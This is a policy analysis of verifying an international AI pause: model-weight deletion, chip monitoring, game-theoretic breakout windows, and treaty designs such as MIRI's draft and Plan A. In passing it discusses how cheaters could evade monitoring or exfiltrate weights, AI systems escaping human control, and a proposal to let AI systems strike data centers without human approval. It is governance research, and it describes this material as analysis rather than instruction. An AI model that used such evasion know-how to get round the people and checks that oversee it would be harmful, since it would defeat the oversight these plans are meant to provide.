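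Chips normally have to decrypt a model to run it, which gives a cheating owner another chance to take it. In a system NVIDIA describes, a chip receives the decryption key only after a signed report shows that its hardware and software are in an approved state. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* covers a similar system, but only addresses protecting a model while it runs, not other dangers such as insecure backups. These systems also have to withstand attacks by whoever owns the building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. The strictest alternative would be a chip with one model's weights built permanently into the metal, so it could run nothing else. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes this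 as possible in theory but extremely restrictive, and each model would need its own manufacturing process.

A third party could also take custody of the weights. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model treaty against superintelligence, states would report medium-sized training runs to an international agency and give it copies of the resulting models on request. The agency could then check whether a site was running the model it had declared. But custody of weights is a much weaker restraint than custody of uranium. Iran no longer had the enriched uranium it shipped abroad under the 2015 deal, whereas a state that sends its weights to a custodian can keep a copy. The custodian's copy is also another target for thieves.

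Custody is more useful for a model that has never left a guarded building. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping weights inside a data center with strong security and monitoring the site closely. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for such a site, with one-way data links, fixed software and very limited physical access. RAND says engineers could build it with proven technology, though these limits make it unsuitable for most customers.

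A slow cable would also help because, as MIRI notes, its bandwidth limits how much data anyone can steal through it. At one megabit per second, sending out a terabyte would take three months instead of 13 minutes. The same cable could still carry the text of about 600 conversations at once, at 200 characters a second each. Guards would still have to stop people from walking out with a drive. If the host government sent troops to take the weights, the guards could do little more than raise the alarm.

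### Controlling the chips instead

If inspectors can't find every copy of a model, they can try to control the chips that would run it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to do this:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
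- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of intelligence agencies

Together, these measures are meant to show that a state uses its declared chips as it claims and has no large hidden data centers. The three measures that rely on people are the closest to ready, while much of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attacks. Baker and colleagues study only activities that use thousands of chips for months, which include large training runs and mass deployment, but someone with a retained model could run it on 16 chips.

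At a monitored site, inspectors could look for much smaller violations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes computing a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all information that enters or leaves a data center. The operator could not alter the record later without changing the fingerprint. Inspectors could then have a secure on-site computer rerun randomly chosen pieces of work to check that they came from an approved model.

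The number of checks matters far more for retained models than for training. If inspectors make n random checks and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that the banned share of the work, p, is below about 3/n, the approximate solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. After 300 clean checks at a site with 1.5 million H100s, up to 1% of the work, equal to 15,000 chips, might still be banned. Those chips would take more than five years to train a 10^27-operation model, but they could immediately run over 900 copies of a retained one. After 100,000 clean checks, the limit falls to 45 chips, enough for two copies. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expects inspectors to screen millions of workloads a day, which would be more than enough if the equipment worked and the operator could not bypass it.

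Some other controls would stop new training without affecting retained models. Scher and Thiergart favor dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still run existing models but could not efficiently join a large training run. Each 128-chip group could run eight copies of a forbidden model.

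Hidden chips are a bigger problem. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) concluded that as violations require less compute, finding hidden chips would be the first enforcement task to become impossible. Satellites can reliably spot data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the necessary compute to shrink gradually, but retained weights reduce it all at once, from what training a model requires to what running it requires. A site just too small for satellites to spot reliably could run about 600 copies of the model.

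*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets much lower limits. States would have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and open it to monitoring. They could not train an existing model further with more than 10^23 operations, a ten-thousandth of what GPT-6 Astra's training took. Its articles on training, chips and research do not order states to delete existing models, so the plan relies on limiting the scale of their use. But an undeclared cluster just within the limit could run one copy of a trillion-parameter model. Such limits would work fairly well against a state that needed thousands of copies to gain an advantage, but much less well against someone who needed only one, for example to help design a biological weapon.

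### Reasons to keep the weights

Safety researchers need existing models to study misbehavior and test ways of correcting it. The same draft treaty lets its agency make exceptions for purposes such as safety evaluations and medical technology. Inspectors also need the weights to rerun samples of a model's work. Deleting models already in service would disrupt civilian life, much as removing chips would.

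Keeping weights also protects a state if others cheat. In the disarmament section, the cheater's lead was (D + C + R) − B, where R is the time the rival needs to catch up. Suppose a state secretly keeps a model that both sides had promised not to use, and restarts it almost at once, so B is close to zero. Suppose also that detection takes one month and the decision to respond takes two.

| What the honest state has | Time to catch up | Cheater's lead |
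|---|---|---|
| Its own shelved model | A few days | About 3 months |
| No model, but 1.5 million H100s | 1.5 to 3 months | 4.5 to 6 months |
| No model and 100,000 H100s | 10 to 12 months | 13 to 15 months |

The argument for letting states keep model weights is close to Schell's case for letting disarmed states keep the means to rebuild their bombs. If nobody can verify deletion, an order to delete the weights would take away honest states' insurance against cheating, while a cheater may lose nothing. But an honest state that kept a shelved model could restart it within hours if its government changed its mind, and its rivals would know this. Anyone who stole the model would not be bound by the agreement.

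The case for deleting weights is therefore strongest when a model is much more capable than any the public can download, only a few people have ever had access to it, and stray copies are unlikely. It is weakest when the model is no better than the best open-weight one, because anyone could download an equivalent the next day.

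## Does the time to respond shrink during an AI pause?

Even while every state honours a pause, the time governments would have to respond to a breakout may shrink. A ban on training large models does not by itself stop anyone from building data centers, so a state that breaks out in the third year may have many times more chips than it had on the first day. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this effect for two rival countries. In its main example, the time to respond falls by about half within two years. After about 19 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

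The direction of this change is convincing for any pause that lets the stock of chips grow. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, chose most of the inputs for illustration, so the date is not a forecast.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan models two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The pause begins when the leader's AI can automate machine learning engineering. Both countries then stop improving their AI models but continue safety research. Gan uses this setup to estimate how long a follower that secretly resumed would take to catch up with the halted leader.

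The follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a certain amount of capability each month, a. It also learns from the leader, for example by copying its methods or distilling its models, and this closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, δ. If G is the gap and the leader stands still, the gap changes at the rate:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

Starting from a gap of G₀, the gap after t months is:

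G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG₀/a)

Suppose the leader halts when the gap is 100 points, the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month, and learning from the leader closes 13.2% of the remaining gap each month. The follower starts at a pace of 16.6 points a month, which would close the gap in six months. Those six months are the raw lead, the number of months by which the follower trails while both countries are moving. But the follower has less to learn as it gets closer, so it slows down. After six months it has closed 69 points and its pace has fallen to about 7.5 points a month, so the last 31 points take another six months. The leader therefore stays ahead for 12 months, twice its raw lead.

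Gan took the raw lead and the catch-up time from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation. It puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. Its guess is that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The estimate of the lead fits reasonably well with Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Nobody has measured the catch-up time, because the leader has never halted.

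The catch-up time also applies only if the follower learns gradually. A follower that stole the leader's weights would catch up at once. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies are far from secure against a determined state.

### What more chips do to the catch-up time

In the full model, the follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. That research would therefore be twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same because neither country is improving its models.

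A follower that breaks out on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits until month 12, it needs 8.61 months, and if it waits until month 24, it needs 5.74. By month 24 its research is four times as fast, but the catch-up time falls only by about half because extra chips do not help the follower learn from the leader any faster.

If detection, decision and response take five months in total, as in earlier examples, the leader would have seven months to spare on the first day of the pause and about three weeks two years later. Powell's model of war is about shifts in power, but a government that compared only the two countries' best AI models would see no shift here.

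### When is cheating worth the risk?

A longer window makes a timely response possible, but the follower must also expect to lose by cheating. Gan assigns each outcome a value, the same for both countries:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

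These values come from simple assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A pause by both is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

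If inspectors catch the cheat in time, its rival restarts and both countries race, which leaves the cheat with 1.0. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails. If p is the chance of getting caught in time, honesty is at least as good as cheating when:

2.5 ≥ 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p), so p ≥ 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%

Inspectors could miss two out of three secret breakouts and still deter them, because a cheat would lose about twice as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding.

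The next step is to turn this probability into an amount of monitoring. Let m be the average number of findings that inspectors would make per month if someone were cheating, and w the response window in months. The chance of at least one finding within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). Reaching 32% requires mw to be at least 0.383, which Gan calls ξ, the temptation to break out:

m ≥ ξ/w

If the window is half as long, the countries need twice as much monitoring. With a 12-month window, they need 0.032 findings a month, so a violation would go unnoticed for 31 months on average.

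Monitoring also can't cost a country more than the 1.5 it gains when both pause instead of racing. Gan sets this cost at 27m for each country, where m is the number of findings a month, so neither will accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056, findings a month. Both conditions hold only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or 6.89 months using unrounded figures. Gan calls this the critical window.

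| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Value of pausing after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The window drops below the critical length in month 18.9. From then on, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for it. Even before that date, the agreement is possible but not guaranteed, because each country's best choice is to race if it expects the other to race.

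Many governments would find a 32% chance of detection far too low. It would deter a rival that values the outcomes exactly as Gan does, but a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Holding its chance of success below 5% at the start of the pause would take about eight times as much monitoring, which is 4.5 times the most that either country would pay for. Even if both countries spent on monitoring everything they gained from cooperating, they would catch only 49% of breakouts in time.

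The 32% also depends on how much a government values strategic control. If control were worth 8 instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch half of all breakouts. The critical window would rise to 8.9 months, and the agreement would last about 11 months instead of 19.

### Rivals that are more alike

Gan varies the main example in several ways. The pause is due to last 36 months in every case.

| Case | Window at the start (months) | Last month in which the agreement is worth keeping |
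|---|---|---|
| Main example | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 12.0 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 12.0 | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 12.0 | 25.5 |
| Follower has the leader's compute but is still six months behind | 4.4 | Never |
| Equal rivals; a six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never |
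| Equal rivals; a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals; an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |

When monitoring costs half as much, the model stops at month 31.8 because the pause would end before a cheat could catch up. Equal safety research helps by making the pause itself less dangerous. Gan's simulations suggest it would cut the remaining risk by about a third, which makes keeping the agreement more valuable and cheating less tempting.

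A follower with as much compute as the leader does not depend on learning from the leader, so it does not slow down as it gets closer. It needs only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Neither country would sign an agreement at the original price, and although they could at half that price, by Gan's formula the agreement would be worth keeping for only about five months.

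Gan's main follower does its own research as fast as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute, and China probably has more than that. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, and China as a whole has received about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States since 2022. Under the rule that four times the compute doubles the speed, 7% of the leader's compute would give the follower about a quarter of the leader's research speed. In the nearest case that Gan calculated, the window starts at 9.1 months and the agreement lasts until month 8. With a seventh of the compute, the agreement would end sooner, between months 2.5 and 8. These comparisons ignore differences in researchers' skill and in how each country divides its chips, but they suggest that 19 months is too long for the United States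 and China, even if all of Gan's other inputs are right.

If the rivals have equally capable models, either one moves ahead as soon as it cheats. The catch-up time is zero, and no amount of monitoring can help if merely being ahead is decisive. Gan therefore asks how large a lead a cheat would need, measured by the progress a country would have made at full speed in the first months after the pause began. If that distance is Δ months and research speed grows at the rate γ, a cheat that starts in month d needs:

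w = (1/γ) ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1)e^(−γd)]

At the start of the pause, w equals Δ. w shrinks as d increases, because the cheater covers the same distance with more chips. An agreement between equals can therefore work only if a small lead is worth little.

The main example also gives the leader's rival a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. This overstates the rival's time, because the leader accumulates chips too. If the leader needs 12 months of full-speed progress for a decisive lead, the rival's time to respond shrinks faster than the leader's, and the agreement ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

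### Is the monitoring cost realistic?

The date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring, for which Gan gives no evidence. At the start of the pause, each country would spend 0.86 of its gain of 1.5 on inspectors who take 31 months on average to find a violation. Cutting that average to one month, the detection time in this report's simplest examples, would cost 27, or 18 times what the agreement is worth. If one-month detection cost no more than 1.5, the critical window would be about 12 days. The agreement would then last much longer, and its limit would probably be the time governments needed to decide and restart.

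Gan does not count the harm monitoring can do to security, such as by exposing the military secrets that Coe and Vaynman found states trying to hide from inspectors. Including it would lower the amount of monitoring that countries accept. Openness could also shorten the window directly by helping the follower learn. In the 100-point example, doubling the share of the gap that the follower closes each month would cut the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by a co-author of the AI Futures Project's pause scenario, estimates that secret projects could use 38% of the progress made under full research transparency, compared with 7% if researchers worked in isolation. The essay still favours openness, partly because outsiders could then judge safety rules much better.

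Another doubtful assumption is that a temporary lead is valuable. Gan simulated a follower that breaks out on the first day while the leader waits out the full 36-month pause. The follower passes the halted leader but has nobody left to learn from, and its own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed. After restarting, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. A breakout would therefore benefit the follower only if it could use its lead before then, for instance in a cyberattack or a military confrontation. If finishing first matters most, this follower gains little by cheating, and the leader has less reason to worry about having less time to respond. A follower with as much compute as the leader would be harder to overtake.

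### If chip stocks stop growing

In the catch-up formula, the date of the breakout matters only because it changes *a*, the speed of the follower's own research. If compute and the other inputs stay constant, a follower that breaks out in month 24 starts with the same gap and the same chips as one that breaks out on the first day. Both therefore need the same time to catch up, about 15 months with Gan's parameters. The time to respond shrinks when a pause restricts training but leaves chip production alone.

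Slower growth in compute also helps. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which means it quadruples each year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, growth would be even slower during the pause, with a doubling about every 18 months. The table applies Gan's formula for equal rivals to these rates, assuming that a 12-month lead is decisive.

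| Compute doubles every | Agreement lasts until month |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 12.4 |
| 9 months | 17.1 |
| 18 months | 31.4 |
| Never | No limit from compute |

Even at the slowest of these growth rates, the agreement would end about halfway through that scenario's five-year pause unless monitoring became cheaper or more effective.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reached a similar conclusion four months before Gan, without a formal model. It examined how fast AI could improve itself after an agreement collapsed. Using the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes self-improvement about five times as fast, it calculated that a hundredfold increase in compute would compress a year of development into about two weeks. It suggested freezing chip production and allowing slow software improvements instead.

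That would bring its own problems. The essay on Plan A points out that inspectors can physically guard chips, while new methods leak to secret projects. Spare compute would also let developers choose safer but less efficient methods. And a freeze on chips alone would not keep the window constant if researchers kept finding better training methods. Forethought describes the same danger in a plan that lets companies publish new methods but bans the use of dangerous ones. The banned methods would accumulate during the pause, and a cheater could adopt them all at once.

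### A race too dangerous to restart

Everything so far depends on the honest country restarting once it catches its rival cheating. In the main example it would, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6. But that calculation is based on a 40% chance of catastrophe, whereas in Gan's own simulation of AI development, a race from the first day of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time.

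With an 80% risk and the other inputs unchanged, restarting is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2. Waiting is worth more as long as there is any chance of surviving the rival's advance. The leader would therefore rather let its rival win than restart. Because the rival would know this, even perfect monitoring would not deter a breakout. The declining state in Fearon's argument has the same problem.

Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable. In Gan's simulation, the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. By month 10.4, the time to respond is too short for the countries to pay for enough monitoring, so the agreement can support itself only for the about four months in between.

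The agreement does not last longer when the danger is smaller. Gan also ran a version in which a race carries a 28% risk of catastrophe. The threat to restart is credible from the first day, but the countries gain so little by pausing that they stop paying for adequate monitoring almost immediately, or after 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much. Governments that expect a race to end in disaster have the strongest reason to want a pause, but they may find it hardest to convince a rival that they would restart.

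## Can an AI agreement be designed to lengthen breakout time?

If chips accumulate and training methods improve during a pause, governments will have less and less time to respond to a breakout. Negotiators could counter this by starting every country from weaker models, taking chips away, restricting research or making a departing state wait. The main proposals differ in which of these measures they rely on. Under one of them, Plan A, governments would let breakout time become very short and try to respond even faster.

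### A limit set by breakout time

In September 2026 a writer on the forum LessWrong proposed designing an AI pause the way negotiators had designed the Iran deal. Most plans for a pause identify a dangerous level of capability and stop short of it. This one would stop early enough that a skilled and well-funded team would still need two to three years to build a dangerous model. The writer reasons that because AI models help to build their successors, going from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous model takes less time than going from 60% to 80%. A model at 80% might be harmless itself but leave too little time to catch someone who continued development.

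The writer defines danger as full automation of AI research or the ability to help someone carry out a mass attack with a new virus, and thinks the leading companies may be only one to two years from full automation. Freezing development at today's frontier would therefore leave too little breakout time, so the writer proposes destroying the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. The authority running the pause could also tighten the restrictions later. If someone leaked a better training method, it could order the deletion of the strongest permitted model. If someone released a model above the limit, it could cut the number of chips anyone may hold.

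By the writer's figures, deleting models would not be enough. The best open-weight models, which would remain available, are six to eight months behind the frontier. Going back to their level would lengthen a breakout time of one to two years to between 18 and 32 months, which might miss even the lower end of the target. Hidden copies or quick retraining could undo that gain, so most of the added time would have to come from a limit on chips.

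The earlier training formula gives a rough idea of how strict that limit would be. The table shows the largest number of H100s that would still take two years to complete a training run.

| Operations a dangerous model needs | Most chips allowed | Most chips allowed after one year of better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 40,000 | 13,000 |
| 10^28 | 400,000 | 130,000 |
| 10^29 | 4 million | 1.3 million |

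Nobody knows which row is right. The United States has received very roughly 14 million H100-equivalents, so it would have to give up about 97% of them under the middle row but could keep more than a quarter under the bottom row. If negotiators chose the middle row and 10^27 operations turned out to be enough, the run would take ten weeks instead of two years.

The writer expects errors and would rather aim for three years of breakout time and get one than aim for one and get four months. But a threefold margin covers only about one year of ordinary progress in training methods. Even for Iran, whose centrifuges inspectors had counted, one critic put the breakout time at three months when officials put it at twelve. Experts are further apart on AI. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* finds evidence for rapid progress towards automated AI research, but is less clear on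 how much that would speed up capabilities. Estimates also depend on which capabilities count as dangerous, because a model that could help with a biological attack may be much closer than full automation of AI research.

A breakout time of two or three years is therefore too uncertain to enforce directly. As in the Iran deal, the agreement would have to limit things that inspectors can count, and breakout time would help negotiators compare packages of limits. The writer suggests, for example, that permitting GPT-6 with a given number of chips might leave about as much breakout time as permitting the weaker Fable 5.0 with twice as many.

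The movable limit is harder to defend. Each reduction would force some company to delete a model its customers were using, based on an estimate that the company's government could dispute. A rival government would also have a commercial reason to call for the reduction.

### Registering chips and restricting research

A more detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen draft articles with commentary. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a thousandth of what was used to train GPT-6 Astra. Runs above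 10^22 would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

Every government would have 120 days to find all clusters more powerful than 16 H100s, register them and move them into declared facilities. Each government would update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction.

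The figure of 16 comes from a breakout calculation. Using fast, low-precision arithmetic, an undeclared cluster at the limit of 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to reach the banned level of 10^24. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that clusters this small are hard to find. They think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

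The plan adds much less time against a government that breaks out openly. Declared chips would keep doing civilian work, so a government could use them as soon as it expelled the inspectors. By the earlier estimates, it could train and test a model on the scale of GPT-6 Astra in 1.5 to 3 months at a site as large as Colossus 2. The agreement could require slow connections between chips, and the government would have to replace these before training the model, but nobody has estimated how long that would take.

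Scher and colleagues raise this objection themselves. If governments dismantled AI chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided this was not clearly worth losing every civilian use of the chips, so they rely on monitoring and enforcement instead. Gathering chips in a few known places lets other governments disable them more quickly, which helps enforcement but does not lengthen breakout time.

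The draft does address the main reason the response window shrinks in Gan's model. The Council could cap the number of AI chips made each year, allowing enough to replace old ones and modestly expand approved uses. This cap would be easier to enforce than most parts of the plan because one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But both governments on the Council would have to agree to the cap, and China is building its own supply chain.

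Even with a cap on chips, better methods could keep cutting the operations needed by a factor of three each year, or a factor of a thousand in a little over six years. The 16 chips that now need two years to reach the banned level could then train the equivalent of GPT-6 Astra in the same time. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

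The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training of general-purpose models, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Each government would penalise banned work. A technical body would organise interviews with researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

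This is probably the least enforceable part of the plan. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, by the draft's estimate, and perhaps only hundreds are critical to the strongest models. Governments could track a group that small, but millions of people know the basics of the field, and Scher and colleagues concede that a project on a new kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. A ban would slow progress by ending open publication and large budgets, but no one could be sure by how much.

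It would also give governments a reason to watch scientists and punish some kinds of teaching and publishing. The closest American precedent is a 1946 law that treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, and the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse these powers, but reply that superintelligence would probably give far more power to the few people who controlled it. This is a reasonable answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it will not persuade anyone who doesn't.

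The draft's rules for inspecting suspected secret sites are also weak. An inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block one on its own soil. Each could still rely on its intelligence agencies and any whistleblowers, but these would provide weaker evidence than a visit.

### How long should a departing state have to wait?

A state leaving the MIRI agreement would have to give 12 months' notice. During that year it would hand over all its registered clusters and its chip-making equipment, or disable them under supervision. After leaving, it could still face what the draft calls protective actions, including sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes, if there was credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say they found little precedent for such demands on a state that withdraws.

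In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026), a researcher at ETH Zürich, imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO that limits the size of training runs, and arrives at a notice period for withdrawal of four months. If a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a run at the limit and starts to build a data center, a member should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt site is 12 months, but a developer has completed one leading data center in about four, so Finke chose four. That is shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

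A long notice period protects the remaining members from the one that leaves, while a short one protects the departing member from a country outside the agreement. The table shows how long a departing state would need, from the day it gave notice, to train and test a model on the scale of GPT-6 Astra. It assumes that the state honours the notice period, uses it to prepare its staff and software, and has a site as large as Colossus 2 unless it has given up its chips.

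| Exit rule | Time from notice to a tested model |
|---|---|
| No notice | 1.5 to 3 months |
| Four months' notice, chips kept | 5 to 5.5 months |
| 12 months' notice, chips kept | 13 to 13.5 months |
| 12 months' notice, chips removed | At least 3 to 4 years |

If governments needed four months to decide and respond, as in the report's first example, Finke's rule would leave them a month or slightly more to spare. Removing the chips adds far more time than lengthening the notice period. The figure in the last row may be too low, because the MIRI draft would also stop members from selling chips to a state that had left.

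A government set on racing could keep its chips, but doing so would be an obvious breach. Like a radar in the wrong place under the ABM Treaty, it would warn others without their having to judge motives. The more serious objection is that governments may not sign an agreement that could be so damaging to leave. Finke warns that members are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty.

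Removing the chips would also defeat the purpose of Finke's exit clause, since a state without chips could not stay ahead of a country outside the agreement. Under the MIRI draft, members would deal with outsiders through export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, force. The better rule therefore depends on whether members can stop outsiders. Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

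Finke also wants the agreement to end after five years unless members agree on conditions for relaxing it or extend it by two years. In the meantime, a new organisation would propose those conditions, which would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape human control. A fixed end date makes an agreement easier to sign, but companies that expected the agreement to lapse could spend the final year preparing to train. Breakout time would then be shortest just before the restrictions ended, much as Iran's would have been under the 2015 deal.

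### Chips that need a rival's permission

Scher and colleagues describe three stronger options that they left out of their main text. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. They could build chips that run only while several governments keep approving their licences. Or they could put important data centers in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy them if the owner left the agreement.

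A requirement to renew chips' licences regularly is harder to evade than a remote shutdown command. A government might block the command by cutting the data center's connection to the outside world, but a chip that needs renewals would stop once they no longer arrived. How well this works depends on how long each licence lasts. Suppose a state openly starts a 19-day training run just after its chips have received new licences, and its rival refuses the next renewal. One-week licences would stop the run before it was half finished, while one-month licences would let it finish.

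Short licences would also give the rival a powerful means of coercion. It could threaten to stop another country's commercial and medical AI within a week over an unrelated trade dispute. Requiring approval from, say, any three of five governments would make it harder for one government to do this, but a state allied with three of them could keep its chips running after breaking the rules.

Locks that would withstand a determined state don't exist yet. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop them, and think fitting them to existing chips might take another one to two years. A state that kept the chips on its own territory could spend that time, and every year afterwards, looking for a way around the locks.

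### Plan A

Plan A, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, combines revocable licences with data centers abroad. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, the United States and China would find about 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centers that each country could audit. They would raise a shared ceiling on capabilities in the early 2030s, then pause mid-decade, once models were about as capable as the best human experts. In the scenario, those models would spend years working on how to make superintelligence safe, and development would resume around 2040.

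The plan includes a restart because its designers expect any agreement to weaken. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously degrading within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, the chance over five years would be about 29%. The essay gives around a 20% chance that a secret project overtakes the agreement or is on course to. It estimates that a competent Chinese project would have 0.5% of the world's compute. That share of the chips sold through 2025 would be about 100,000 H100s, enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-6 Astra in 289 days.

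The audits may be fairly cheap. The initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan.

Plan A does little to lengthen breakout time. It would pause AI development once very capable models are in use, but let the stock of chips keep growing. Forethought calculates that by 2040 there would be enough compute for a year of AI self-improvement to take less than a day if the agreement broke down. Governments could not meet and impose sanctions that quickly.

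The plan would let each country destroy the other's new chips. Each country's chips would need regular messages from the other to keep running. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its data centers for long, but each could wreck its own equipment before the other captured it. The designers fear that if the sites were farther from the rival, the two countries might fight over them, or the owner might successfully defend them.

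Each country would keep a smaller reserve of chips outside this arrangement, in proportion to what it had before the deal. If the deal collapsed, each would have only its reserve, so a state that broke out would have fewer chips and a longer breakout time. The designers hope this would make a collapse less dangerous than a race with all the new chips still running.

Forethought doubts that the rival could act fast enough. Before the chips were destroyed, a cheat might disable the shutdown mechanism, send troops to guard its data centers, or copy out its new models and methods. Astral Codex Ten describes connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, but these would do less to stop new methods from getting out. Hosting also gets harder with more than two powers. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centers near China, the United States would have to trust China to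 destroy them.

The rival might also decide not to act. If the United States cheated, China could enforce the deal only by giving up its own data centers too. In the scenario, China has more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but its reserve would be only a tenth as large as the American one. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent a quick recovery, and by then these could make up most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then cause the same destruction.

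The restart would require the two governments to agree on each increase in the ceiling, but an online critique of the plan, *AI 2040*, objects that the plan has no real procedures for making decisions. Without such procedures, one government could withhold consent to get something else it wants, or the two could raise the ceiling before the safety research was ready.

Forethought's proposed freeze on chips would be easier to reverse than Plan A's build-up. Governments that begin with few chips can allow more later, but those that have built data centers would find it very hard to destroy them once people depend on them. That is a good reason to begin with a register and a cap on production, which rely mostly on counting physical objects. Foreign hosting and licences could then apply to any new chips that governments allow.

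| Measure | Part of breakout time affected | What inspectors must verify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the strongest models | Adds training time | That no copies remain | Hidden copies; quick retraining if the state has many chips |
| Removing chips | Adds time to regain chips and to train | How many chips remain, and where | Loss of civilian services |
| Capping chip production | Stops training time from shrinking as chips accumulate | Output of chip factories | Slower growth in civilian use; factories outside the agreement |
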